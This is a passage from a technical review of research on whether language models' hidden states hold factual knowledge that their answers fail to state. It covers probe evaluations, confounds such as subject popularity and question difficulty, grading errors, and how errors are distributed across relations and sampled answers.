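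| | Passes reverse questions | Fails reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Passes direct questions | 64.6 | 18.3 |
| Fails direct questions | 9.4 | 7.7 |

GPT-5 recalls about 28% of encoded facts in only one direction, and for a third of those it succeeds only in the direction that is usually harder. It recalls more than half of the facts that it misses on direct questions when the question is reversed. The form of the question therefore changes which facts appear to be encoded but not recalled. Some of these differences must be noise, since a model that recalls a fact about half the time can pass one test and fail another by chance.

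The fact itself still matters. GPT-5 fails the reverse questions for 45% of the facts on which it fails the direct ones, but for only 22% of the others. Popularity also affects GPT-5's recall more than direction does, with a gap of 25 points between the least and most popular fifths of facts and 9 points between directions. The comparison somewhat favours popularity, because it uses the two extremes and requires the model to pass all four questions, but these results still don't support the claim that direction matters more than the fact.

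The evidence for this view is stronger when the form that changes is the language of the question. In the tests by Sok and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B answered 53% of MKQA's questions correctly in English and 29% in Arabic without a cue. At least 45% of the facts it could state in English were missing from its Arabic answers, unless the grader was much stricter in Arabic, which the researchers did not check. But a model may not have stored a fact in a way that it can use in both languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found that recall in each language rises with how often the training text states the fact. Some of the gap between English and Arabic may therefore be due to rarity rather than form, because a fact that is common in English text can be rare in Arabic text.

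## The view that part of the pattern comes from what probes read

A fourth view is that part of the pattern comes from what probes read, rather than from what models fail to state. A probe learns whatever feature of the hidden states best separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data, and that feature may not be whether the answer is true. It could be how familiar the subject is, how strongly the model is drawing on what it learned about the subject, or how hard the question is. All of these vary with popularity, so a probe's advantage over the model's output could differ between famous and obscure entities even if the model had the same amount of unstated knowledge about both.

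### Errors that resemble recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, rather than whether the result is true. For example, training text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago. A model may rely on that link when it wrongly states that Obama was born in Chicago, and it would rely on the same link when Chicago is the right answer to a question.

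The researchers built 12,293 incomplete sentences from Wikidata, each to be completed with a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, both without instruction tuning, completed them by greedy decoding and were right 29% and 27% of the time.

To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name, which stops later tokens from drawing on it, and measured how far the output probabilities moved. They called an error associated if

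$$\text{JS}(p, p') > \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \text{JS}(p_c, p'_c)$$

Here *p* and *p'* are the model's output probabilities with and without access to the name, and *C* is the set of correct answers. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. An associated error therefore depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. All other errors are unassociated. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

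This threshold is high, since many correct answers must fall below their own average. The unassociated class therefore probably includes errors that depended moderately on the name. The test also doesn't show that the wrong answer was popular or that the model had stored the right one, so an associated error is only a possible case of crowding out.

Associated errors produce hidden states much like those of correct answers. By layer 25 of Llama, the average cosine similarity between hidden states at the last token had dropped to about 0.2 in both groups, because information about each person had pushed the states apart. For unassociated errors, it was still about 0.5. In those cases, little information about the person reaches the last token, so the states mostly reflect the wording that all the prompts share and form a cluster that a probe can easily detect.

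### How well probes detect each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, using 1,000 examples of each class for training and 200 for testing. They also tried several scores that need no access to hidden states. The table gives the AUC for Llama. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Score | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
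|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Page views of the person's Wikipedia article | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row is the sceptics' best evidence. Page views alone, without any information from the model or its answer, separate correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUC of 0.87. A probe could therefore come close to an AUC of 0.93 by detecting how familiar the person's name is.

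Familiarity can't explain the 0.69 on associated errors, because page views do no better than chance there. The hidden states must contain something else that distinguishes these errors from correct answers, though not very well.

A further experiment suggests that the model also has difficulty telling associated errors from correct answers. After Llama was fine-tuned to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It also declined 28% of questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly.

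### What this does to comparisons by popularity

Cheang and colleagues sorted the people into three bands by monthly page views. For Llama, the lowest and highest bands divide as follows:

| Popularity of the person | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors are much more common in questions about popular people, but even there they account for only 14 of every 48 errors. In the lowest popularity band, they account for about one in 95.

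That difference alone could make a probe look better on rare facts. Suppose a probe separates associated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.69 and unassociated ones with an AUC of 0.93, regardless of popularity. Its AUC on a mixture of errors is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind is:

$$\text{lowest band: } \tfrac{1}{95}(0.69) + \tfrac{94}{95}(0.93) \approx 0.93$$

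$$\text{highest band: } \tfrac{14}{48}(0.69) + \tfrac{34}{48}(0.93) \approx 0.86$$

Only the mix of errors changes between famous and obscure people, even though the probe appears to find more in the hidden states about the obscure ones. The 0.93 would probably be lower within a single band, where the probe could gain less from detecting familiarity.

If probes mistake wrong answers associated with the subject for true recall, they will also miss hidden knowledge when a model gives a popular wrong answer. Suppose a model has stored both a film's director and its more famous producer, and names the producer when asked for the director. A probe that responds to the strength of an association may score the producer at least as highly as the director. The researcher would then record no hidden knowledge, even though the model had stored the right answer and a stronger association had displaced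 it. Low probe scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence against the crowding-out view.

It is less certain that the measured gap shrinks in these cases, because the output scores get worse too. In Llama, the last-token probe beats answer probability by 0.20 on associated errors and by only 0.07 on unassociated ones. Agreement among sampled answers is a better output score for associated errors, and using it reduces the probe's lead to 0.07 as well. The corresponding leads in Mistral are about 0.01 and 0.03. These comparisons are approximate, because Cheang and colleagues tested agreement on a separate, smaller sample and did not ask the models to judge their own answers, as P(True) does. The results suggest that probes detect much less when associations mislead the model, but not that the probes' advantage over the output is consistently smaller.

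Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison using Llama-3.1-8B's answers about pairs of scientists. For some pairs, the model had correctly answered separate questions about each scientist, which showed that it knew the relevant facts. On those pairs, three detectors that use internal states had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.73, and three based on uncertainty in the output had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59. A checker that could read both scientists' full profiles reached 0.93, so bad labels are not the main reason for the low scores. Internal states again gave a modest advantage over the output, but neither kind of detector was close to reliable.

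### Comparing across questions and within one

All of these AUCs pool answers to different questions, so a probe can score well without being able to compare two answers to the same question.

Imagine 100 easy questions, of which a model answers 90 correctly, and 100 hard ones, of which it answers 10 correctly. A probe detects only whether the question is easy. It gives every answer to an easy question a score of 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.1. A randomly chosen correct answer comes from an easy question 90% of the time, and a randomly chosen wrong answer comes from a hard question 90% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

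$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90$$

This probe gives every candidate answer to a given question the same score, so it contains no information about which answer is right, even though it would look like an excellent detector of wrong answers. K compares only answers to the same question and counts ties as failures, so the probe's K is zero. If small random differences broke the ties, K would be about 0.5.

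A probe can also rank the candidates for each question correctly but separate right from wrong answers poorly when questions are pooled. For example, it might give the right answer to one question 0.8 and a tempting wrong answer 0.6, but give right answers to other questions only 0.5. In the pooled data, that wrong answer would look correct. The AUC of 0.69 on associated errors therefore does not show that a probe would rank those errors above the right answers. Cheang and colleagues scored only the answer that the model gave, so their results can't show whether it would.

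### A case where the two comparisons diverge

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made both comparisons with the same probe. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times. The study used Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. The model answered synthetic logic puzzles by using a list of facts and rules to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

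The probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in attempts that had not yet stated an answer. On the first set of questions, it predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

Question difficulty could explain much of this, so Kirin generated 1,164 more questions and specified the new analysis in advance. Adding hidden states to the token probabilities raised the AUC by 0.153. When the baseline also included six features of the question, such as proof length and the number of rules, hidden states raised it by only 0.053, from 0.681 to 0.734. The 95% interval for that increase is −0.006 to 0.109. Part of the drop may come from a change in how Kirin combined the two kinds of information.

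On the same set, Kirin paired right and wrong answers to the same question, which keeps difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%, while the baseline did so in 52%. A probe can therefore distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question even if, across questions, it adds little to a baseline that accounts for difficulty.

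Holding the question constant still leaves some confounds. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the model reached its wrong answer sooner than its right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest, so it may have detected that the model was about to answer early. On the 73 pairs, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read only the visible text scored 72%, about as well as the probe.

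The result is also narrow. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly, consistent with chance, and a test on a second version of the model was inconclusive. None of these tasks involves recalling a stored fact. For research on factual questions, the study is useful mainly because it shows that the two kinds of evaluation can produce different results, and that a text-only classifier is a worthwhile control for both.

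*PARALLAX* (2026) uses a control of this kind on six sets of questions and documents. It trains a classifier on a numerical summary of the text alone. If a method that reads the model's internal states does no better than this classifier, the paper treats that method as a detector of wording. The concern about wording is greatest for datasets whose prompts contain both a correct and an invented answer, because the two may differ in style.

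### Small models and obscure facts

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, applied a strict difficulty baseline to factual questions. The main test set has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. They cover well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training text (such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony), and events after the model's training.

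The probe read Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state just before the first token of its answer and predicted whether the answer would be right. Kazei compared it with four classifiers that did not use the hidden state. They used the question's words, or features such as its length and any year it mentioned. Two also used the subject area, and one of those two also used a label for whether the question was well known, obscure or about a later event. The table compares the probe's accuracy with that of the best of the four classifiers.

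| Questions | Best baseline | Probe | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Before the training cutoff | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Obscure only | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

The probe was 12 points more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome, which would be right for 70% of all questions. The stronger baselines showed that most of this gain came from information available in the question itself. On obscure facts, the hidden state added nothing measurable, although there were only 153 such questions and accuracy varied by about six points between test splits.

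This seems to count against the idea that hidden states hold the most untapped knowledge about rare facts, but it may be specific to Qwen. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat the best baseline by 25 points on PopQA and 21 on TriviaQA, and most of the advantage remained when Kazei removed questions the model had declined to answer. For Qwen, the margins on these datasets were about 4 and 10 points. The probe gained only about 6 points on PopQA with a larger Qwen model of 4 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei suggests a factuality stage in Llama's training may be responsible.

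A good deal of even Llama's 25-point margin may come from familiarity with the names in the questions. A question's wording reveals little about how famous a name is, but the hidden state can reflect how often that name appeared in training. In Cheang and colleagues' data, page views alone accounted for most of the separation between correct answers and unassociated errors. PopQA includes page views, so adding them to its baseline would show how much of the margin remains.

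A more basic limit of these results is that the probe's scores can't identify a right answer that the model has stored but failed to state. The probe reads the prompt before the model has produced any answer, so it gives one score per question and can't rank candidate answers. A high score means the model will probably answer correctly, and a low score means it probably won't.

### What K removes and what it leaves

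Gekhman and colleagues anticipated this problem. They point out that a probe may classify individual answers well because it detects uncertainty, and that knowing an answer is wrong does not imply knowing the right one. K avoids much of this by comparing answers to the same question. To see why, suppose that a probe's score, before its conversion to a value between 0 and 1, is the sum of three parts:

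$$S(q,a) = d(q) + g(a) + t(q,a)$$

The first part, *d*, depends only on the question and includes its difficulty and the subject's popularity. The second, *g*, depends only on the candidate answer and includes how famous it is. The third, *t*, depends on whether the two belong together. When the probe compares a right answer *a* with a wrong answer *w*, the difference is

$$S(q,a) - S(q,w) = [g(a) - g(w)] + [t(q,a) - t(q,w)]$$

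Because the difficulty term cancels, a probe that responds only to easy questions or familiar subjects does not get a higher K. This answers the simplest version of the sceptical argument. The same holds for the comparison between popular and rare subjects, provided that researchers compute K separately for each group.

The popularity of the answer does not cancel out. A probe that favours famous names will rank right answers too high when they are more famous than the wrong candidates and too low when they are less famous. Which happens more often depends on the question. Ni and colleagues found that wrong birthplaces were usually more popular than the right ones, while wrong directors and performers showed little or no such pattern. A probe with a fixed preference for famous answers would therefore produce different values of K on these questions even if the model knew them equally well.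 P(True) may share this preference, which would remove some of the effect from the gap. A simple check would be to score every candidate by its page views and compute K from those scores.

The third part, *t*, does not isolate truth either, because it includes anything that links the candidate to the question, such as a French surname for a French novelist or frequent mentions of the two names together. A probe that responded only to such links would have a high K where the right answer had the strongest link and a low K where a wrong answer did. Comparing answers to the same question therefore does not remove the concern about associated errors.

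Still, some results are hard to attribute to these cues. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model gave that answer a probability below 1% and produced no correct answer in 1,000 samples. The paper's counts suggest that questions about spouses had at least 100 distinct candidates on average, so an uninformed probe would seldom rank the single right answer first.

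### Training on questions the model gets right

The probe is trained only on questions the model answered correctly, which may also introduce a bias. One risk is that a probe learns to detect probability instead of truth. Some earlier researchers ran this risk by pairing correct answers with invented wrong ones, to which the model would usually assign a low probability.

Gekhman and colleagues sampled their wrong answers from the model, which reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the correct greedy answer will usually be more probable than the sampled wrong one. However, a probe that had learned only to prefer probable answers would rank the right answer near the bottom in the 7.2% of cases just described, so this shortcut would lead the researchers to miss knowledge rather than to detect it falsely.

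A shortcut based on wording could have the opposite effect. The researchers kept a training question only if the model's answer matched the database's answer exactly, and they later added database answers to the test candidates by hand. If sampled wrong answers differ in style from database names, a probe could learn to recognise the style. The researchers compared the probe with the model's output scores but not with a classifier that reads only the question and candidate, which would have shown how much the style helps to identify correct answers.

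The selection of training questions matters most for crowding out, where a popular wrong answer displaces a fact the model knows. The training set contains no such cases, because the model's greedy answer is correct in every training pair. The probe may therefore learn to treat the most strongly associated answer as correct, a rule that favours the wrong answer when a fact has been crowded out. The probe can still succeed, as it did on the Volvo B58, but K is likely to understate hidden knowledge in these cases.

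How the training questions were selected may also lower K for rare facts. The models answered only about a fifth of the test questions correctly, and the facts they can state are probably better known than the rest. A probe trained on those facts may work less well on obscure ones, where the signal in the hidden states may be weaker or take a different form. More data of the same kind would probably not help, since Gekhman and colleagues found that 1,000 training questions worked almost as well as 2,000. A more informative test would be to train a second probe on questions where the greedy answer was wrong but a sampled one was right, then compare the two on new questions at each level of popularity.

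## Whether the gap differs by relation

The size of the gap may depend on which relation a question asks about, as well as on how famous the subject is. A model that doesn't know which country a town is in can still guess correctly, but it has almost no chance of guessing whom a politician married. Gekhman and colleagues tested four relations: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. In each one, the probe beat every output score in all three models, on both K and the stricter K\*.

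The most extreme cases of hidden knowledge also occurred in all four relations. When the researchers added the database's answer to the sampled candidates, the probe's average K\* rose in all twelve combinations of model and relation. In each combination, the probe therefore ranked some answers above every wrong candidate even though 1,000 samples had missed them. When answers were scored by their probability instead, adding the database's answer never raised K\* and lowered it in seven combinations.

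It is less clear how much the gap differs between relations. The researchers chart the scores for each relation, but their written results give only averages by model and don't discuss whether the relations rank in the same order in all three models. The averages do imply that at least one of Gemma's relations has a larger gap than any of Llama's. Llama's four gaps are all positive and average 14%, so none can exceed 56%, and Gemma's average is 57%.

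The significance tests compare the probe with the best output score within a relation, not one relation with another. Each relation has between 400 and 448 test questions per model. Suppose the probe's advantage in K varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.35, a figure chosen only for illustration. The standard error of the difference between two relations is then

$$0.35 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{430}} \approx 0.024$$

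Two relations could therefore differ by almost five points of K through chance alone.

### Why these four relations

The researchers rated 24 relations in EntityQuestions on two criteria. They called a relation easy to guess if it has few possible answers and the same answer can fit many subjects. They called it well defined if it has a single answer at a clear level of detail.

| Rating | Relations |
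|---|---|
| Hard to guess and well defined | spouse, manufacturer, record label, author, child |
| Well defined but easy to guess | occupation, musical genre, country of location, country of origin, capital, language, playing position |
| Hard to guess but not well defined | founder, owner, creator, performer, birthplace, place of death, place of education, headquarters, place of founding, location (two versions), claim to fame |

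They left out "child" to save computation and because knowing someone's child often depends on knowing their spouse. Places make up much of the last group because an answer may name a city, a state or a country. If the database lists Houston and the model answers "Texas", a grader must either accept a vague answer or reject a true one.

Some of the ratings are debatable, because how easy a relation is to guess depends on how often the most common answer is right, not just on how many answers there are. Birthplace is rated hard to guess because there are so many towns, but Ni and colleagues found that models often fell back on a few large cities. Capital is rated easy because there are only about 200 national capitals, but each normally belongs to one country, so a fixed guess would almost always be wrong. The four chosen relations also differ in how often the most common answer is right.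 A record label represents many artists and a manufacturer makes many products, but few people are the answer to more than one question about a spouse.

### How guessing hides the gap

Suppose a model knows a fraction *k* of the facts in a relation and gives the commonest answer to all other questions. If that answer is right for a fraction *p* of them, then

$$\text{accuracy} = k + (1-k)\,p$$

As a hypothetical example, a model might know the country for 20% of towns and guess "the United States" for the rest. If that guess is right 30% of the time, the model's accuracy is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%, and more than half of its correct answers are guesses.

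Now suppose the hidden states identify the right country for 40% of the towns, and the probe favours the same default for the rest. Its top choice is right for 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 58%. In general,

$$\text{measured gap} = (1-p)\,(k_{\text{internal}} - k_{\text{stated}})$$

The true gap of 20 points therefore appears as 14. The relative gap shrinks much more, from 100% to 32%.

K has the same weakness. Imagine a relation with four possible answers, which are right for 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of questions. A score that ignores the subject and ranks the answers from commonest to rarest would earn

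$$K = 0.50(1) + 0.30\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right) + 0.15\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right) + 0.05(0) = 0.75$$

Its K\* would be 0.50, twice the chance level. If the probe and the output scores can both rely on common answers, both start high and have less room to differ. Leaving out guessable relations avoids this problem, but the 40% average gap then comes from relations where guessing hides relatively little.

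Another solution is to balance the answers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) describes a test called BEAR, which is designed to avoid imbalanced answer distributions. BEAR turns each candidate answer into a statement, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" or "Balach Marri died in Iran", and checks whether the true statement has a higher log-likelihood than the false ones. If each of *n* answers is right equally often, a model that always gives the same answer is right only once in *n* questions, so researchers could include relations whose answers are countries or occupations. BEAR computes an external score, but researchers could also apply a probe to the same statements.

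A probe could also benefit directly from common answers, by learning that certain record labels are usually right. A later version of *Inside-Out* adds a control for this and for the broader concern that probes respond to wording. The researchers trained classifiers on the words of the question and answer, or on the averaged input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer). On a test set with one right and one wrong answer per question, these classifiers were 49% to 51% accurate, compared with 64% for the probe.

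So repeated answers and obvious differences in wording probably don't explain the probe's overall result. But the control pools all four relations, so it could miss an effect confined to one. Villuri and colleagues, by contrast, report that in their tests on generated answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on hidden states. They also found that rough rules for labelling answers as correct can create a signal for a probe to detect, so label quality matters too.

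### Grading errors by relation

Gekhman and colleagues checked their automatic grader by hand on 1,080 answers, none of which exactly matched the database's answer. The grader had accepted half of them and rejected the other half. The table's final column, calculated from the published question counts, shows how many of the 500 questions per relation and model the researchers dropped. They dropped a question whenever the grader returned an error on any of its answers.

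| Relation | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers that match the database exactly | Questions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record label | 100% | 39.6% | 2.2% |
| Spouse | 96.4% | 19.5% | 5.8% |
| Author | 94.0% | 35.0% | 0.9% |
| Manufacturer | 90.8% | 18.6% | 6.4% |

The sample contained 135 accepted answers for each relation. The percentages imply that about 15 of these were wrong for manufacturers, 12 for authors, six for spouses and none for record labels. Chance could explain the difference between authors and manufacturers, but not that between manufacturers and record labels.

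Companies are probably harder to grade because they have parents, divisions and brands. For the Volvo B58, the database's answer was "Volvo Buses", and the grader also accepted "Volvo", which is reasonable. A stricter grader might reject "Volvo", and a careless one might accept "BMW". The table shows K recalculated from the six published candidates under each of these grading changes.

| Labels | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe | Probe's K\* |
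|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.38 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1 |
| "Volvo" counted as wrong | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 |
| "BMW" counted as right | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0 |

The probe's lead over P(True) falls from 0.38 to 0.20 with the stricter grader and to 0.11 with the error-prone one. Wrongly accepting "BMW" lowers the probe's K, because the probe correctly gave it a low score, and raises the K of answer probability, because the model was likely to say it. If most wrongly accepted answers are like this, grading errors make the gap for manufacturers look smaller than it is.

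Adding more candidates doesn't fully solve the problem. Spouse questions had roughly 200 distinct candidates each, and the grader accepted only a few per question. A wrongly accepted answer can change K considerably because it joins this small group, while a wrongly rejected one is added to the many wrong answers and hardly affects K, though it can still turn K\* from 1 to 0.

The grader may also wrongly reject more correct answers than its published recall of 100% suggests. The researchers found no wrong rejections among the 135 rejected answers they checked for each relation, and they acknowledge that true recall is probably slightly lower. That result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 2.2%. At that rate, about 6,900 of the 311,324 answers about spouses that the grader rejected would be correct, twice the estimated 3,426 correct answers it accepted. The true number is probably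 far smaller, since it is usually clear whether two names refer to the same person, but the sample is too small to establish this.

The hand check also can't detect true answers that are missing from the database, because annotators judged only whether each answer meant the same as the database's answer. The researchers removed questions with several listed answers, but the database may list only one of a musician's two record labels. The grader would then reject the other label, and a probe that correctly ranked it highly would score lower. The grader's perfect score for record labels therefore shows that it matched names well, not that every answer it rejected was false.

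Relations also differ in how many forms a correct answer can take. For each correct answer that matched the database exactly, the models produced about four other correct forms for manufacturers and spouses, but only about 1.5 for record labels. K tests whether all of these forms outrank every wrong answer, which is more than a user needs.

In an example from *Inside-Out*, one model ranks five answers as right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right, and another ranks them as wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong. The first model ranks a right answer first but has the lower K, 3/6 against 4/6. (The paper prints 3/10 and 4/10, but two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs.) So choosing the probe's top answer won't necessarily help most on relations with a large gap in K.

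Comparing K\* between relations is even riskier, because K\* also depends on the number of wrong candidates. If a score had an independent 0.99 chance of ranking the right answer above each wrong one, its K\* would average about 0.82 with 20 wrong candidates and 0.13 with 200.

### Confusion between relations

A model may also retrieve a true fact about the subject that answers a different question, such as who produced a film instead of who directed it. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* suggests that this risk is greater for popular subjects. The paper compares activity in the feed-forward layers of Llama-2 models, which earlier research links to stored facts, as the models answer questions about different relations.

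The study sorted PopQA questions into five popularity bands and used the seven relations with at least 50 questions in every band: birthplace, genre, producer, director, screenwriter, composer and author. It then calculated the cosine similarity between activations for each pair of relations. In the largest model, Llama-2-70B, activations for different relations were more similar for popular questions in almost every layer. At every level of popularity, activations were also relatively similar among the five relations whose answers are creators.

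If similar activations lead the model to mix up its facts, errors about famous films should often name someone who worked on the film in another role. That would fit the view that associated answers displace known ones. The study measured how similar the activations were but did not check whether wrong answers came from another relation. Its statistical test covers one late layer and gives a one-sided p-value of 0.097, which is significant at the 10% level used in the study but not at the usual 5% level.

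The activations may also be similar because the questions have similar subjects. The most popular questions may mostly be about the same kind of well-known film, while the least popular ones have more varied subjects. Questions about the same film would add little to the similarity, because if each film appeared once per relation, at most 50 of the 2,500 question pairs for any two relations could share a subject.

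The study also found that the models paid less attention to the words that name the subject and the relation in popular questions. This might explain the confusion, since a model that gives little weight to the word "director" could plausibly return the producer. But the study recorded only the highest attention score among all these words, so the drop may have nothing to do with the relation.

The study also found that answers to popular screenwriter questions varied more in accuracy across ten wordings than answers to obscure ones, and interprets this as a sign of strain. A simpler explanation is that the models rarely answered the obscure questions correctly in any wording. The standard deviation of a model's scores is about 0.22 if it is right 5% of the time and 0.50 if it is right half the time. Variation would therefore rise with popularity even if fame caused no confusion.

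Researchers could test for confusion more directly by looking up every other fact that a database lists about the subject and counting how often the wrong answer is one of them. The questions in *Inside-Out* are not ideal for this because most concern obscure subjects, and only one of their relations, "author", is among the seven compared for similarity. *Inside-Out* also dropped "child", which a model might easily confuse with "spouse".

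### What four relations can support

Some relations may be easier for a probe to read. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes to recognise which relation a text expresses, not whether an answer is right. The probes' precision varies with the range of possible answers, how well connected the entities are and how similarly the examples are worded. The same properties could affect a probe that detects right answers, so the measured gap could differ between relations even if the model left equally many facts unstated in each. Gekhman and colleagues used one probe for all four relations. They report that separate probes led to similar conclusions in early experiments, but give no figures by relation.

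The gap could also vary with how difficult a relation is for the model. In a test by Villuri and colleagues, an ant moves around a grid and the model judges whether a stated final position is correct. On paths too long for the model to follow, its output scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to chance. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the output scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. If recall works similarly, the gap should be largest for relations the model knows partially, and small for those it knows almost completely or hardly at all.

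The four relations show that hidden knowledge is not limited to one kind of fact. Two have people as answers and two have organisations, so they provide no evidence about dates, numbers or places. Four relations are also too few to explain why the gap might differ. They can be ranked in 24 ways, so a property unrelated to the gap has a one in 12 chance of ranking them in the same order as the gap or in the reverse order. If researchers tried five independent properties, such as difficulty or the popularity of the subjects, the chance of at least one such match would be about 35% even if none were related to the gap.

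Finding the same order in all three models would add only a little evidence, because the models answered largely the same questions and had the same grader. A stronger test would include the 20 other relations that Gekhman and colleagues rated but did not use. The relations with easily guessed answers would need a balanced mix of answers, and those that aren't well defined would need a grader that handles several levels of detail consistently.

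## Whether known answers lose to one strong rival or many weak ones

When a model fails to state a fact it has stored, its wrong answers can help explain why. Suppose researchers sample 30 answers to the same question. If the question hardly activates the stored fact, the model has little information to use beyond the type of answer required, so its replies should be scattered over many names. The view that hidden knowledge lies mostly in rare facts predicts this pattern. If a wrong answer has instead crowded out the right one, as the crowding-out view holds, the same wrong name should keep coming up.

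A known answer that loses to one strong rival may still be a clear second, but to lose to many weak rivals it has to be about as improbable as they are. For example, an answer with a probability of 5% loses to a rival with 80%. If the remaining 95% is instead spread evenly over 95 names, at 1% each, the right answer is the most probable one, and greedy decoding will usually state it.

Neither pattern is conclusive. The two explanations overlap because other answers can more easily outcompete a rare fact. A model that doesn't know a fact may also repeat one default answer, as when models named large cities as the birthplaces of basketball players.

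### Sorting errors by repeated sampling

Before Gekhman and colleagues defined hidden knowledge, Orgad, Toker and colleagues sorted errors this way in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). They tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each with and without instruction tuning, and sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. The examples below come from the instruction-tuned Mistral.

| Type of error | Definition | Example |
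|---|---|---|
| Consistently wrong | One wrong answer appears at least 15 times | Welsh town that became a World Heritage Site in 2000: Caerleon 29, Blaenavon (right) 1 |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer each appear at least 5 times, with counts no more than 5 apart | Letter found in no US state's name: X 15, Q (right) 15 |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers appear | Author of *The Kill List*: 22 names, including Frederick Forsyth (right) once |

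These types can overlap, because a wrong answer that appears 15 times leaves room for more than ten others.

In the examples of consistent errors, the rival is usually closely related to the right answer. Asked which French Canadian became prime minister in 1968, Mistral gave Jean Chrétien, a later French Canadian prime minister, 21 times and the right answer, Pierre Trudeau, four times. Asked who became famous for her extravagant hats after a 1940 film musical, it gave Betty Grable, one of the film's stars, 27 times and Carmen Miranda, the right answer, once. The crowding-out view predicts such errors, but the researchers picked these examples to illustrate cases where their probe found the right answer.

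They had trained this linear probe to detect wrong answers from the hidden state at the answer's last token. For each question, they used it to pick the one of the 30 sampled answers most likely to be right, then compared its accuracy with that of greedy decoding, a random choice from the sample and the most frequent answer. The table gives the percentage of right choices for the instruction-tuned Mistral. For the "consistently wrong" and "many answers" types, it covers only questions with at least one right answer in the sample, since otherwise there would be none to pick.

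| Type | Greedy | Random | Most frequent | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 88 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Two competing answers | 32 | 45 | 50 | 78 |
| Consistently wrong | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
| Many answers | 23 | 19 | 38 | 56 |

Orgad and colleagues conclude that the probe helps most when the model shows no preference for the right answer. The probe outperforms greedy decoding by 33 to 46 points for the three types of error, but by only one point for questions the model mostly answers correctly.

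This comparison may overstate the importance of single strong rivals. If questions are chosen because one wrong answer dominates, greedy decoding is bound to do badly and the most frequent answer is always wrong. A random choice from the sample is a fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, the probe gains 38 points when one wrong answer dominates and 37 when there are many wrong answers. The corresponding gains are 21 and 24 points for the tuned Llama, 17 and 20 for the untuned Llama, and 7 and 17 for the untuned Mistral. None of the four models shows a clearly larger gain for a single strong rival.

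A probe is less likely to guess correctly when there are more candidates. A probe with no information about the World Heritage Site could choose Blaenavon over Caerleon up to half the time, if it gave each town a single random score. A similarly uninformed probe would rarely pick Forsyth out of 22 names. Choosing correctly in 56% of cases with more than ten candidates is therefore stronger evidence of stored knowledge than choosing correctly in 53% of cases that may have only two or three.

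However, some of the knowledge behind scattered answers is visible in the outputs. Taking the most frequent answer raised the tuned Mistral's accuracy on these questions from 23% to 38% without using hidden states. The probe beat this method by 18 points for the tuned Mistral and 12 for the tuned Llama, but it was only one point better for the untuned Llama and four points worse for the untuned Mistral. Greedy decoding can miss knowledge when a model's errors are scattered, but in the untuned models, counting answers recovers about as much of that knowledge as the probe does.

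Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to recognise the type of error from the hidden states behind the greedy answer. The probes detected questions with many answers with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but detected consistent errors and pairs of competing answers with AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.68. Similarly, Cheang and colleagues found that errors closely associated with the subject look much like correct recall.

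### Correct answers that never appear

Thirty samples will miss many answers that the model seldom gives. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and still found no correct one for 56% of questions. When they added the database's answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those with no correct sampled answer.

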